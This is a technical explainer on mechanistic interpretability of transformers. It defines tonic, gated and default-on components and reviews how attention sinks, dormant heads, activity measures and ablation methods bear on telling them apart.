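# Telling always-on components from context-triggered ones in transformers

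## What it means for a component to be always on or switched on

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at every position. It has dozens of layers, each containing many small components that run in parallel. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what these components compute. In a typical result, disabling one component makes the model lose a particular ability, such as repeating a name from earlier in the text.

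A component often matters in some contexts and not in others, and this can happen for two reasons. It may write the same output on every input, while later components use that output only occasionally. Or it may write almost nothing until something in the text triggers it. The two cases can look identical on the prompts a researcher has tried, but they differ on new kinds of prompts, so predicting a model's behaviour there requires knowing which case applies.

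Here, a *component* is any part of a transformer whose output a researcher can record and replace: an attention head, a neuron, a sparse feature, or an adapter (a small block of weights that fine-tuning adds to a finished model). A *tonic*, or always-on, component has nearly the same output on every input, whatever effect that output has later. A *gated*, or context-triggered, component has an output that stays near a resting value until the context meets some condition.

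### How components read and write

At each token position a transformer keeps a long vector of numbers, the residual stream. It starts out as a vector that stands for the token itself, and every layer then adds to it twice, once from the layer's attention heads and once from its feed-forward block. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update, with the normalisation steps left out, as

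x(next layer) = x + attention output + feed-forward output.

Components add to the residual stream without overwriting what is already there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer "reads" by taking a linear projection of the stream and "writes" by adding its result back in. Whatever a component adds remains available to all later layers, unless one of them writes the negative of it. The paper reports hints of such deletion in neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, and notes that the deletion might operate only in some cases. A later component that takes an earlier one's output as input is a *reader* of it. The stream has hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions and a single head often works in only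 64 or 128 of them, so a component can easily write something that most later components do not read.

After the last layer, the model converts the stream into one score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Lowering one token's logit alone by 2 therefore divides the ratio of its probability to any other token's by e², or about 7.4.

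Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. Each head has two separable parts. Query-key matching determines which positions the head attends to, and the output-value part determines what it copies from them. In the matching, the current position supplies a query vector, each position up to and including the current one supplies a key vector, and the dot product of the two is a matching score. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt mentions a visit to Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". When the researchers removed the signal for "name of an aunt or uncle" from the keys of the heads involved, and changed nothing else in those heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead.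 The heads could still copy, but they could no longer find the right position to copy from.

Softmax turns the matching scores into attention weights that must sum to one, so a head cannot attend to nothing. If a head can attend to three positions and all of them match badly, with scores of 0, each gets a third of the attention and the head writes an average of three irrelevant values. Trained models mostly avoid this with an *attention sink*, a position (usually the first) that receives the attention a head does not give to content. If the first position always scores 4 and the other two score 0, the first gets 96 percent of the attention. If one of the others then becomes a real match and scores 8, it gets 98 percent and the sink gets about 2 percent.

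*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the sink to this missing "null" option. In the account it reviews, the sink position also develops a value vector close to zero, so a head attending to it adds almost nothing to the stream. Experiments support this explanation. A variant of softmax that adds 1 to the denominator, so that the weights can sum to less than one, cut the attention on the first token from 65 percent to 3.3 percent.

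The feed-forward block consists of *neurons*. Each neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream with its input weights and passes the result through a nonlinear function. It then multiplies its output weights by the function's output and adds them to the stream, so it always writes along the same direction, in varying amounts. If the function turns negative numbers into zero, the neuron writes nothing unless the dot product is positive.

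Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. To find more specific units, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a vector from inside the model as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. The set typically has 16 to 128 times as many directions as the vector has dimensions, and each direction is called a *sparse feature*. Training penalises the total activation, so a feature adds to the penalty on every input where it is active. This makes the method poorly suited to capturing a contribution that never varies, and a researcher who looks only at sparse features will probably find far more context-triggered components than always-on ones.

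There are two standard ways to test whether a component matters. *Ablation* replaces its output with a reference value, such as zero or its average over many inputs. *Activation patching* copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Zhang and colleagues express the result of either as F(component replaced) − F(component left alone), where F is a single number such as the logit of the correct token.

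### Output, reader and effect

A component's output on an input x can now be written as

a(x) = b + g·T(x).

Here b is the resting output, which is present on every input. T(x) is 1 when x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and g is what the trigger adds. Both b and g are vectors in the residual stream. The *trigger condition* is the set of inputs for which T(x) is 1.

The effect of the component on, say, one token's logit is

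effect = w(x)·a(x),

where w(x) measures how strongly the later parts of the model read the direction in which the component writes. If the output goes straight to the logits, w(x) is nearly the same everywhere, apart from a rescaling by the normalisation steps. If it reaches the logits through a later head, w(x) depends on whether that head attends to the position where the component wrote. If it goes through a later neuron, w(x) depends on whether that neuron is above its threshold. The product is an approximation. A large output can itself push a reader over its threshold, and then the effect no longer grows in proportion.

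The two formulas lead to four cases. The table gives numbers for each, treating output and reading strength as single quantities along one direction.

| Case | Output without / with the condition | Reading strength without / with | Effect without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant output, constant effect | −2 / −2 | 1 / 1 | −2 / −2 |
| Constant output, context-dependent reader | −2 / −2 | 0 / 1 | 0 / −2 |
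| Gated output | 0 / −2 | 1 / 1 | 0 / −2 |
| Default-on output | −2 / 0 | 1 / 1 | −2 / 0 |

*Constant output with constant effect* means that g = 0 and w(x) does not vary. The component acts like a fixed number added to the model's calculation. Attention sinks are a natural candidate for the constant output, because the value vector at a sink is small but not always zero. Su and colleagues describe work that split a head's output into the part from sink tokens and the part from all other tokens. The sink part was nearly identical across positions and inputs, so it amounted to a constant bias. A GPT-2 model trained with an explicit bias of this sort in its attention did not develop the sink. This work establishes that the output is constant, but whether its effect is also constant depends on the components that read it.

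With a *constant output and a context-dependent reader*, g is again 0 but w(x) changes. The component writes the same thing everywhere, but how much a later component uses it depends on context. *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory* (Traylor, Merullo and colleagues, 2024) describes a tiny transformer with a reader of this kind. The model had two layers of two heads each, and it had to keep track of symbols stored in two "registers" and report whether a new symbol matched the stored one. The first layer gathered each stored item into a single position. In the second layer, items from the queried register received 92.5 percent of the attention, and items from the other register 3.3 percent. The first layer's output was not constant, since it depended on the symbol. Once written, though, it did not change, and its weight in the next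 answer depended on the query.

In a *gated output*, b is near zero or some other resting value, and g is not. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example, a one-layer transformer trained on an artificial language of 64 characters. The next character is usually drawn from fixed probabilities that depend on the current one and were estimated from Shakespeare. But after a "t", an "e" or a space, the sequence repeats the character before that one. The feed-forward layer learned the fixed probabilities and the attention head learned the repeating. On the 61 ordinary characters, the head attended to the start-of-text token, which had the smallest value vector, and added very little. On the other three, it attended to the preceding position and copied the character there. T(x) is therefore 1 exactly when the current character is one of those three.

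A *default-on output* has g = −b, so the trigger cancels the resting output. The component is active unless a condition in the context switches it off. An example would be a chatbot feature that promotes "I don't know" after every question except those containing a name the model has information about.

In the table, the context-dependent reader and the gated output have identical effects, so telling them apart requires looking at the component's own output, not just the model's answers. A large output does not prove a large effect, however, because a later layer may cancel it, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Ablation alone is not enough to tell the four cases apart either, because their responses to it depend on the value that replaces the output.

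### Two models that agree on every test prompt

Suppose a developer has two models and a hundred test prompts, all of which end in a question mark. In each model, one component affects the logit of the token "maybe". Without that component, "maybe" would have a logit of 3 and "yes", the only other likely token, would have a logit of 2, which gives "maybe" a probability of 73 percent.

In the constant model, the component has b = −2 and g = 0. In the conditional model, it has b = 0 and g = −2, with the question mark as the trigger. The reading strength is 1 in both. On all hundred prompts, both components lower the logit of "maybe" from 3 to 1, and its probability falls to 27 percent. The average effect is therefore −2 in both models, with zero spread. If the developer sets the component's output to zero, the probability of "maybe" returns to 73 percent in both models. No statistic computed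 on this test set can distinguish the two.

Now the developer types a prompt without a question mark, "Tell me whether it will rain." The constant model still assigns "maybe" a probability of 27 percent and outputs "yes", while the conditional model assigns "maybe" 73 percent and outputs it.

A larger test set helps only if it contains prompts without the trigger. If one prompt in a hundred lacks it and the developer draws a hundred at random, the chance that all of them contain the trigger is 0.99 to the power of 100, about 37 percent. If every prompt comes from a template with a question mark, the chance is 100 percent at any sample size. Interpretability experiments often use templates because identically structured prompts make activations easy to compare position by position. To test whether the question mark triggers the component, one pair of prompts that differ only in that mark (a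 *minimal pair*) would be more useful than ten thousand more questions.

Default-on components can also be mistaken for constant ones. A third model might have a component that lowers "maybe" by 2 unless the prompt contains computer code. If the test set contained no code, the component would lower "maybe" by 2 on every prompt, as a constant one would.

Something similar happened with a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers at Anthropic had identified as picking out the right option in multiple-choice questions. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) later examined the same head across a broad sample of text, and none of the examples on which it was most active was a multiple-choice question. The head also took part in classifying sentiment and in following a dialogue between two speakers. Their tentative best guess is that it has one general job, which is to find content that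 the model has marked as relevant and help repeat it. Defining T(x) as "the prompt is a multiple-choice question" would have fitted the original prompts perfectly but been far too narrow.

### Real components are graded mixtures

The four cases are corner points, and real components lie between them. For an attention head with a sink, this follows from the arithmetic. Let p be the share of attention on the sink, s what the head writes when it attends only to the sink, and c the average of what it would write from the other positions, weighted by their attention. Then

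a(x) = p·s + (1 − p)·c = s + (1 − p)·(c − s).

This is the earlier formula with b = s, g = c − s and T(x) = 1 − p. The trigger term T(x) can now take any value between 0 and 1. In the three-position example it was 0.04 without a match and 0.98 with one, which is close enough to a switch for most purposes. A head whose trigger term moved between 0.3 and 0.6 would be neither tonic nor cleanly gated. Because c depends on the text, g does too, so the head can write different things for two inputs with the same T(x).

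Kamath and colleagues found this kind of mixture in heads that handle multiple-choice questions. They broke down the matching scores on a prompt that asked when World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865. One part of the score came from a fixed query-side term that always directs these heads' attention toward correct answers. Another part appeared when the context suggested that a multiple-choice answer was due. The scores determine where the heads attend, one step before their output, but they still combine a constant term with a conditional one, and neither is negligible. Whether such a head is "always on" or "switched on" has no good answer until someone measures how large each part is.

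One component may also have several unrelated triggers. Luger and colleagues describe a head previously known for measuring the width of a line of text, which it does by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also links the pieces of long words that the tokenizer has split, and the two halves of a year such as 1776. Each behaviour has its own condition and its own output, so b + g·T(x) becomes a sum with three trigger terms. The limits of a condition can also be hard to guess from individual examples. When the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones. The four cases therefore work best as descriptions of a component over a stated range of inputs.

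### Where the words come from

In physiology, "tonic" describes sustained activity, as opposed to short bursts, which are called phasic. The best-known tonic cells are in the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help control movement. Their output neurons fire even at rest, at around 30 spikes a second in rodents and 60 in primates, according to *The Computational Bottleneck of Basal Ganglia Output*. This steady firing inhibits cells in the thalamus. When neurons in another structure, the striatum, silence the output neurons, the thalamus can become active. *Cognitive-motor interactions of the basal ganglia in development* describes this arrangement as a gate because it enables a movement without directly causing it. By the definitions above, these output neurons are default-on, since a signal can turn them off. In a transformer, "tonic" refers to sameness across inputs rather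 than over time.

The neuroscience also gives a reason for caution about the label, because cells that seem to fire constantly at rest may not do so during movement. Falasconi, Kanodia and Arber (2025), in *Dynamic basal ganglia output signals license and suppress forelimb movements*, recorded such neurons in mice making complex forelimb movements and found finely varied changes in firing from one phase of the task to the next. *The Computational Bottleneck of Basal Ganglia Output* argues that even perfectly uniform firing would inhibit targets unequally, because total connection strength differs from target to target. This difference between a neuron's firing and its effect on its targets corresponds to the distinction between a(x) and w(x).

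Papers on transformers use several other words for similar ideas, and not always in the same sense. Guo and colleagues call a head "active" on a token if it contributes significantly to the residual stream there, and "dormant" if its contribution is minimal. Because this criterion is based on size, a head that writes the same large vector everywhere would count as active on every token, even though nothing switches it on. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) defines inactive heads as those that a researcher can set to zero with little effect on the model, which is closer to a criterion based on effect. A head with a large constant output that no later component uses would be inactive under that definition but active under Guo and colleagues' definition. "Default" usually describes something that holds for a whole class of inputs until another signal inhibits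 it, which matches "default-on" as defined above.

"Gate" has more meanings than any of the other terms. Many current models have gated feed-forward layers, in which one set of numbers multiplies another before the layer writes its output. Su and colleagues use "gated attention" for designs that multiply a head's output by a learned value. Both kinds of gate are parts of the architecture that are present on every input, and a component that contains one may still be tonic. Traylor and colleagues take the word from research on working memory and distinguish input gates, which control what enters memory, from output gates, which control what a later step retrieves. In their small transformer, the keys serve as input gates and the queries as output gates. An output gate in this sense belongs to the reader, so it changes w(x) in the formulas above but not a(x).

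## Measuring when a component is active

To find out whether a component is tonic or gated, a researcher first needs its *activity profile*, a record of its output over a large and varied collection of text. The collection should mix prose, code, dialogue and several languages, so that rare triggers have a chance to appear. At each token the researcher records the vector that the component adds to the residual stream, then computes the mean of these vectors and how far the individual ones lie from it. One convenient summary is

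constancy = (length of the mean output)² / (mean of the squared lengths).

The score is 1 if the output is the same on every token and 0 if the outputs average to zero. In the toy example with outputs of −2 and 0, the constant component scores 1. A gated component that writes −2 on a fraction q of tokens scores q, so 0.01 if its trigger appears once in a hundred tokens. A default-on component that stops writing on a fraction q of tokens scores 1 − q, or 0.99 with an equally rare trigger. A score near 1 therefore doesn't distinguish a tonic component from a default-on one with a rare off switch. To tell them apart, the researcher has to look at the few tokens where the output is furthest from its mean.

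The distribution of a neuron's activations also helps show whether it is always on or triggered by context. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) recorded neuron activations over 100 million tokens in models that differed only in their random starting weights. Between 1 and 5 percent of the neurons had a close counterpart in the other models. The input to the nonlinear function in these neurons was usually negative and occasionally very large, as would be expected if they turned on only in certain contexts. In the other neurons, the input usually followed something close to a bell curve, with no gap between an off state and an on state, so for most neurons researchers have to choose the threshold that separates "active" from "inactive".

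### Four measures that can disagree

Recording whole vectors for every component takes a lot of storage, so most studies record a single number per component at each token. Four such numbers are common, and each fails in some cases.

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Output norm | Length of the vector the component writes | Whether the vector is always the same, and whether anything reads it |
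| Attention off the sink | Share of a head's attention that goes to positions other than the sink | Whether the values at those positions are large or close to zero |
| Activation above zero | How often a neuron or sparse feature is on | How much the activation varies while it is on |
| Direct logit contribution | The output multiplied by the weights that produce the logits | Effects that pass through later components or through normalisation |

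A head's attention weights always sum to one, so they cannot show on their own whether the head is inactive. A head that puts 99 percent of its attention on the first token is inactive only if the value vector there is small. A head can also be inactive while spreading its attention over ten ordinary words, if the value vectors at all ten are near zero.

*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* compared 12 scores for inactivity in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. When the researchers set every score to mark about 10 percent of the heads in one Llama model, even the two scores that agreed most had in common only 58 percent of the heads that either marked. The researchers then set the marked heads to zero while the models answered MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and counted how many heads they could remove while keeping accuracy within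 1 percent of the original. They could remove 4.6 percent of heads using average attention to the first token, and 12.2 percent using the best of the other 11 scores for each model. In most models, that best score was the head's average output norm relative to its layer. Choosing the best of 11 for each model slightly favors the alternatives, and first-token attention still did best in three of the 14 models. In one OLMo model, however, the researchers could remove only 1.5 percent of heads using first-token attention, compared with 19.5 percent using the best alternative.

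Attention was also the less stable measure. To mark 15 percent of that OLMo model's heads as inactive, the researchers needed a cut-off of 0.077 on MMLU and 0.265 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. These heads were concentrated in late layers on MMLU and in early layers on PIQA. The cut-off for output norm hardly changed between the tests. Someone who looked only at attention would have concluded that different heads are inactive on the two tests, but much of the difference came from the measure. The study took the norm before the head's final projection into the residual stream, which limits how far the result carries over to a(x), because that projection can stretch some directions and shrink others.

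Output norm and direct logit contribution can disagree just as sharply. Gurnee and colleagues found a last-layer neuron in a GPT-2 model with unusually large weights and the most uniform direct effect on the logits of any neuron in the model. It writes in a direction that the conversion to logits almost removes. But a normalisation step just before that conversion rescales the residual stream to a standard size, so a large vector in that direction shrinks everything else. Suppose two tokens have logits of 3 and 1, which gives the first a probability of 88 percent. If the neuron's output doubles the overall scale, the logits become 1.5 and 0.5, and the probability falls to 73 percent while the order stays the same. When the researchers forced the neuron to high values, the predictions did become less certain. In some cases, though, higher activation made the model more certain, so the neuron's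 normal role may be more complicated.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found similar sparse features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Removing some of them changed how uncertain the predictions were, and the change shrank when the researchers held the normalisation factor fixed. A direct logit contribution near zero is therefore weak evidence that a component is inactive, even in the last layer.

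If a researcher knows which later component reads a component's output, they can measure the contribution to that reader. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, did this for attention heads, using neurons that promote a single next word as the readers. They took the dot product of each head's output with the neuron's input weights, and called a head active on a prompt if this was more than two standard deviations above the average for all heads. One head activated the neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". This shows that the head's output in one direction depends on context. The head may well have been writing just as much in other directions on the prompts where it didn't activate the neuron.

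### Active and dormant heads

Attention, output and effect agree much more closely in the work by Guo and colleagues that named dormant heads. Their artificial task, Bigram-Backcopy, has 61 ordinary characters and three triggers. They set each part of the one-layer model to zero in turn. Without the feed-forward layer, prediction after ordinary characters fell to near-random, while copying after the triggers stayed well above random. Without the attention head, copying became worse than random guessing, but prediction after ordinary characters did not change at all. The head was therefore inactive on ordinary characters when measured by effect as well as by output.

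They also explain how this inactivity develops during training. The model had learned both sub-tasks after about 1,000 steps, but the first token's attention score kept rising and its value vector kept shrinking. Each change reinforces the other. Because the first token's value vector is small, shifting attention there removes irrelevant content from the output and adds little in its place, so training raises the score. Once most of the attention goes there, whatever the value vector still contains interferes with many predictions, so training shrinks it further. In their simplified mathematical model, the score grows as half the logarithm of training time, so training ten times as long adds about 1.15. When they replaced softmax with a function that lets the attention weights fall to zero, the model learned both sub-tasks within 200 steps and no attention sink appeared.

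The same study then looked for such heads in Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer language model, and singled out head 25 in layer 16. This head attended mostly to the first token on Wikipedia text but to other positions on GitHub code. Setting its values to zero clearly raised the model's prediction error on GitHub and barely affected it on Wikipedia. The agreement between these two independent measurements is good evidence that the head is gated, but it does not yet identify the trigger. Code differs from encyclopedia prose in indentation, brackets, vocabulary and the amount of repetition, and the head might respond to any of these. The researchers chose this head because its condition was easy to describe, and they note that many others have subtler ones.

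*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats the sink as a gate. If the sink's value is near zero, the share of attention that goes elsewhere, 1 − p, scales the head's output. The paper shows that this share corresponds to the explicit gate in some newer designs. On this view, the heads of a layer resemble a mixture of experts, an architecture that sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks.

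In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models with explicit gates on the attention output. Gates that depended on the current state of the residual stream nearly eliminated the sinks, with little effect on prediction quality. Fixed gates, and gates that depended only on the position or the token, left strong sinks in place. We would expect this pattern if models use sinks to turn heads down in some contexts and not in others. The result is consistent with the earlier finding that an explicit bias in the attention also prevents sinks, because that bias consisted of an extra key and an extra value. A head's attention to the extra key still depends on its query, so the bias lets the head do nothing when the context calls for it.

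A low activity score for a head doesn't show that the model can do without the sink, the position the head attends to when dormant. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that heads specialising in the sink are largely redundant, but that removing the first token itself can badly degrade a model trained to rely on it. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that removing the sink entirely always hurt performance, while moderately weakening it helped.

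### How a neuron switches a head off

Something has to decide when a head rests. One answer, which Gurnee and colleagues proposed before the active-dormant account appeared, is that single neurons do it. A neuron in an earlier layer can write a vector that, once the head turns it into part of its query, matches the first token's key well. The researchers call it an *attention-deactivation neuron*. They searched for such neurons using the weights, with the score

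h = (neuron's output weights) · (W_Qᵀ k_first),

where k_first is the first token's key and W_Q is the matrix that produces the head's queries. A positive score predicts that the neuron will push the head's attention toward the first token, and a negative score that it will pull attention away.

They then tested the prediction on one head in layer 5 and its highest-scoring neuron in layer 4. They deleted only the neuron's contribution to that head's input at the current position. This reduced the head's attention to the first token and increased its output, and both effects were larger when the neuron had been more active. In this pair, the neuron is a gated component and the head is its reader. The head is on by default with respect to this neuron, even if other signals also control it. In few-shot prompts, which begin with worked examples, the gate that turns on label reading also works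 through the attention sink (attention to the first token).

Turning a head down this way is effective because the first token contributes so little. In the median head of GPT-2, the vector the head writes from the first token is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. This vector is the same for every prompt, so it is the resting output b. With 95 percent of the attention on the first token, the fixed part has a length of 0.95/19.4, or 0.049, relative to that average, and the part from other tokens has a length of at most about 0.05. The head then writes a short vector, roughly half of which may be constant.

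### How much a dormant head leaks

Softmax never gives a position exactly zero weight, so a dormant head always lets some content through. In the simplified model of Guo and colleagues, the sink has an attention score of α and each of the M other tokens has a score of 0. The share of attention that leaks away from the sink is

leak = M / (e^α + M).

At α = 8, e^α is about 2,981. With 50 other tokens, the leak is 50/3,031, or about 1.6 percent. With 5,000, it is 5,000/7,981, or about 63 percent. The leak reaches 50 percent at about 2,981 other tokens. To keep it at 1.6 percent with 5,000 tokens, the sink's score would have to rise by ln 100, from 8 to about 12.6.

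These numbers are illustrative and do not come from a measured head. The calculation holds the scores fixed as the text gets longer, whereas a real model may raise the sink's score at later positions or lower the others. The result depends on the gap between the sink's score and the rest, which differs between heads and tokens. The calculation still gives a reason to measure activity at several text lengths, because a head that looks dormant on 50-token prompts could be far from dormant in a long document even though nothing has triggered it.

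Leaked attention also overstates leaked output. If the values at the M other positions point in unrelated directions, the length of their average falls in proportion to 1/√M. From 50 to 5,000 tokens, leaked attention rises 38-fold, but leaked output would rise only about fourfold. If the values share a common direction, their parts along it do not cancel, and the dormant head slowly begins to produce a nearly constant output.

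### Components that hardly vary

For some heads the attention itself is close to constant. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studied six heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that spread their attention widely over the preceding text. He approximated the attention to each position as

(position factor × content factor) / (sum of these products over all positions).

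The approximation typically misplaced only about 5 percent of a head's attention. In these heads, the position factor is broad and the content factor varies little, so the denominator stays nearly the same throughout a text. Gibson could therefore treat it as a constant, measured on a single "calibration" text. With the denominator fixed, the combined output of the six heads becomes a weighted sum in which each word contributes independently of the others.

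By the attention measure these heads are tonic, but their output varies because it summarises the words in the text. Neurons in the same layer receive this output as input. One of them, neuron 704, becomes active in Commonwealth English because words such as "favour", "centre" and "BBC" push it up, while "color", "gotten" and "Texas" push it down. Gibson found it from the weights and the calibration text, even though it was never active on that text. Over 1,000 web texts, the approximation's correlation with the true contribution was 0.95 for the median neuron of this kind. The heads are stable only over a range of text, and the approximation works less well when the density of common words like "the" and "of" is unusual. Programming code shifted the denominators of two of the heads well away from their normal values.

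The clearest near-constant quantities are *massive activations*, single numbers in the residual stream that are thousands of times larger than typical ones. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured them over 100 long texts. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, a constancy of 0.997. A median-sized activation in the same model averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, a constancy of about 0.3.

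The researchers then replaced the massive activations at the layer where they first appear. Setting four of them to zero reduced the model's average accuracy on five tests from 69 to 37 percent, while setting each to its own mean left accuracy at 69 percent. The model therefore cannot work without their constant part, but their small variations contribute almost nothing. They behave like bias terms, the fixed numbers that many neural network layers add to their output.

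This constancy holds only at certain positions. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, while the same entries of the vector have ordinary values elsewhere. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced them to one or two early feed-forward blocks that strongly amplify a particular direction. At the first position a token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map in every prompt, and this map moves nearly any token toward the amplified direction. In the seven models tested, at least 98 percent of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a more specific condition: the massive activation appears when one number in the input to the amplifying block passes a certain level. The block's large output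 is therefore tonic when measured over first tokens but gated when measured over all tokens, so an activity profile needs to state which positions it covers.

Massive activations usually occur at the same tokens as attention sinks, but one is not a reliable sign of the other. In the models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, adding a normalisation step cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but hardly changed the share of heads with sinks. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes another experiment in which a change to training suppressed the massive activations but left the sinks in place.

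A constant vector can also influence the model without passing through attention. Its dot product with a neuron's input weights is the same on every input, so it raises or lowers the threshold for that neuron to become active. This is the idea in the title of *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026). The paper also cites work on a few constant, outlying entries of the last layer's output that always raise the logits of frequent words.

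### Features that are on much of the time

Sparse autoencoders are meant to produce features that are rarely active, but some of their features are active on a large share of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues call a feature *dense* if it is active on more than 10 percent of tokens. How often a feature is active and how constant its value is are separate properties, and most known dense features vary a great deal, so density alone does not identify a model's tonic components. In GPT-2 Small, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes one feature that is active on about 40 percent of tokens and grows stronger toward the end of the context, and another that is active on about 35 percent and is stronger near the beginning. A third tracks the first-token position and is active on about 30 percent, with a most common value between 14.6 and 14.8. When active, it has the most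 nearly constant value of the three, although it is active least often.

Researchers have disagreed about whether dense features are real or by-products of the autoencoder's training. Many come in pairs that point in opposite directions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* conjectures that the second member of a pair is an optimisation failure that cancels false activations of the first. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues argue that each pair represents one quantity that can be positive or negative, which takes two features because a feature's activation cannot go below zero. To test whether dense features come from the model, they removed the directions spanned by those features from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. It learned almost no dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect. The result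 is hard to explain if dense features are only by-products of training, though it does not show that every one has a use.

Some dense features seem to change their meaning with the text. One pair of features in the middle of the model distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When the researchers pushed the model along the direction of such a feature, a language model judge could usually match the resulting text to one of the two themes in that passage. When given examples from other passages, the judge called most of the results unclear. If so, a plot of activation over time would show the component as constantly on, even though what it represents depends on context.

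A truly constant output may not appear among an autoencoder's features, because the autoencoder also adds a fixed bias vector to every reconstruction and can store the constant there without activating any more features. A search for always-on components should therefore examine the bias as well as the densest features.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

Components are often described by finding a theme in the passages where they are most active, but this is close to meaningless for a tonic component. If a component's output is normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the top twenty outputs over a million tokens will all lie above about 10.4. Those twenty passages may well share a theme, but the component is only about 4 percent more active on them than on average.

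A narrow dataset causes a different mistake. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron that is active only in medical text. In a dataset of medical abstracts, it would look always-on. In a dataset of legal contracts, its strongest examples would be whatever activates it slightly, perhaps passages about injury claims, and a researcher might call it a liability neuron. Researchers gave the multiple-choice head in Claude 3.5 Haiku an overly narrow label in a similar way.

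Neo and colleagues call this problem the "interpretability illusion", a term from earlier work showing that one neuron can seem to have different meanings on different datasets. To reduce the risk, they drew 10,000 prompts from the Pile, a collection that combines text from many sources. Each of the 50 sets of top prompts they checked included text from at least two of these sources, and most included text from three to five. They acknowledge that this approach does not cover a neuron's activity below its maximum, which is most of its activity.

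It is better to sample from the whole range of activation, including the middle and the bottom, and to keep a separate profile for each kind of text. One dense feature in GPT-2 Small shows why the middle matters. It appears to detect repetition, but when researchers looked at randomly chosen tokens where it was active, they typically found nothing connecting them.

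## Removing the component and choosing what replaces it

An activity profile records what a component writes, but it does not show whether the rest of the model depends on that output. Ablation can test this, but the output must be replaced with something, and the choice of replacement can determine whether the component seems to matter.

### Four replacement values

*Zero-ablation* sets the component's output to zero to test what the model does when the component writes nothing. It is simple and needs no extra data. But as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the model. If a head writes a long vector on every input, later components were trained with that vector always present.

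*Mean-ablation* replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. Later components still receive this average, but it doesn't depend on the current input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes how this differs from zero-ablation by splitting the output into its mean and its variation around the mean. Mean-ablation removes only the variation, while zero-ablation removes both.

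*Resample-ablation* replaces the component's output with its output on another, randomly chosen input. The component does produce this value, but it may conflict with the rest of the run. There is less conflict if the other input is the second half of a minimal pair, and researchers call that version counterfactual ablation.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced a fourth option. *Optimal ablation* uses the single constant that disturbs the model's predictions least on a chosen set of inputs, which the researcher finds by gradient descent:

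a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(predictions with the output fixed at a, normal predictions),

where L measures how different two sets of predictions are. No other replacement that ignores the current input can do less damage on average. Optimal ablation therefore tests how well the model could perform without any information from this component about the current input.

Li and Janson argue that a replacement can do two kinds of damage. It can delete information the model was using, or it can insert false information, which they call spoofing. Suppose a model chooses between two labels and relies on one component to decide. If that component's information is deleted, the model can do no better than give each label 50 percent, for a loss of 0.69 on their measure. If the researcher instead inserts the component's output from an input with the other label, the model puts all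 its probability on the wrong answer and the loss is infinite. Only the 0.69 reflects the effect of deleting the information, because the infinite loss comes from inserting false information.

### How each case responds

The earlier formula for a component's output, a(x) = b + g·T(x), predicts what each method will find. If r is the replacement value and w(x) the reading strength, ablation changes the logit by

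change = w(x)·(r − b − g·T(x)).

If the trigger appears in a fraction q of the reference inputs, the mean output is b + q·g. Setting r to zero and then to this mean gives

zero-ablation: change = −w(x)·(b + g·T(x))

mean-ablation: change = w(x)·g·(q − T(x)).

The resting output b does not appear in the second formula, so mean-ablation cannot detect a constant output, however strongly later components read it.

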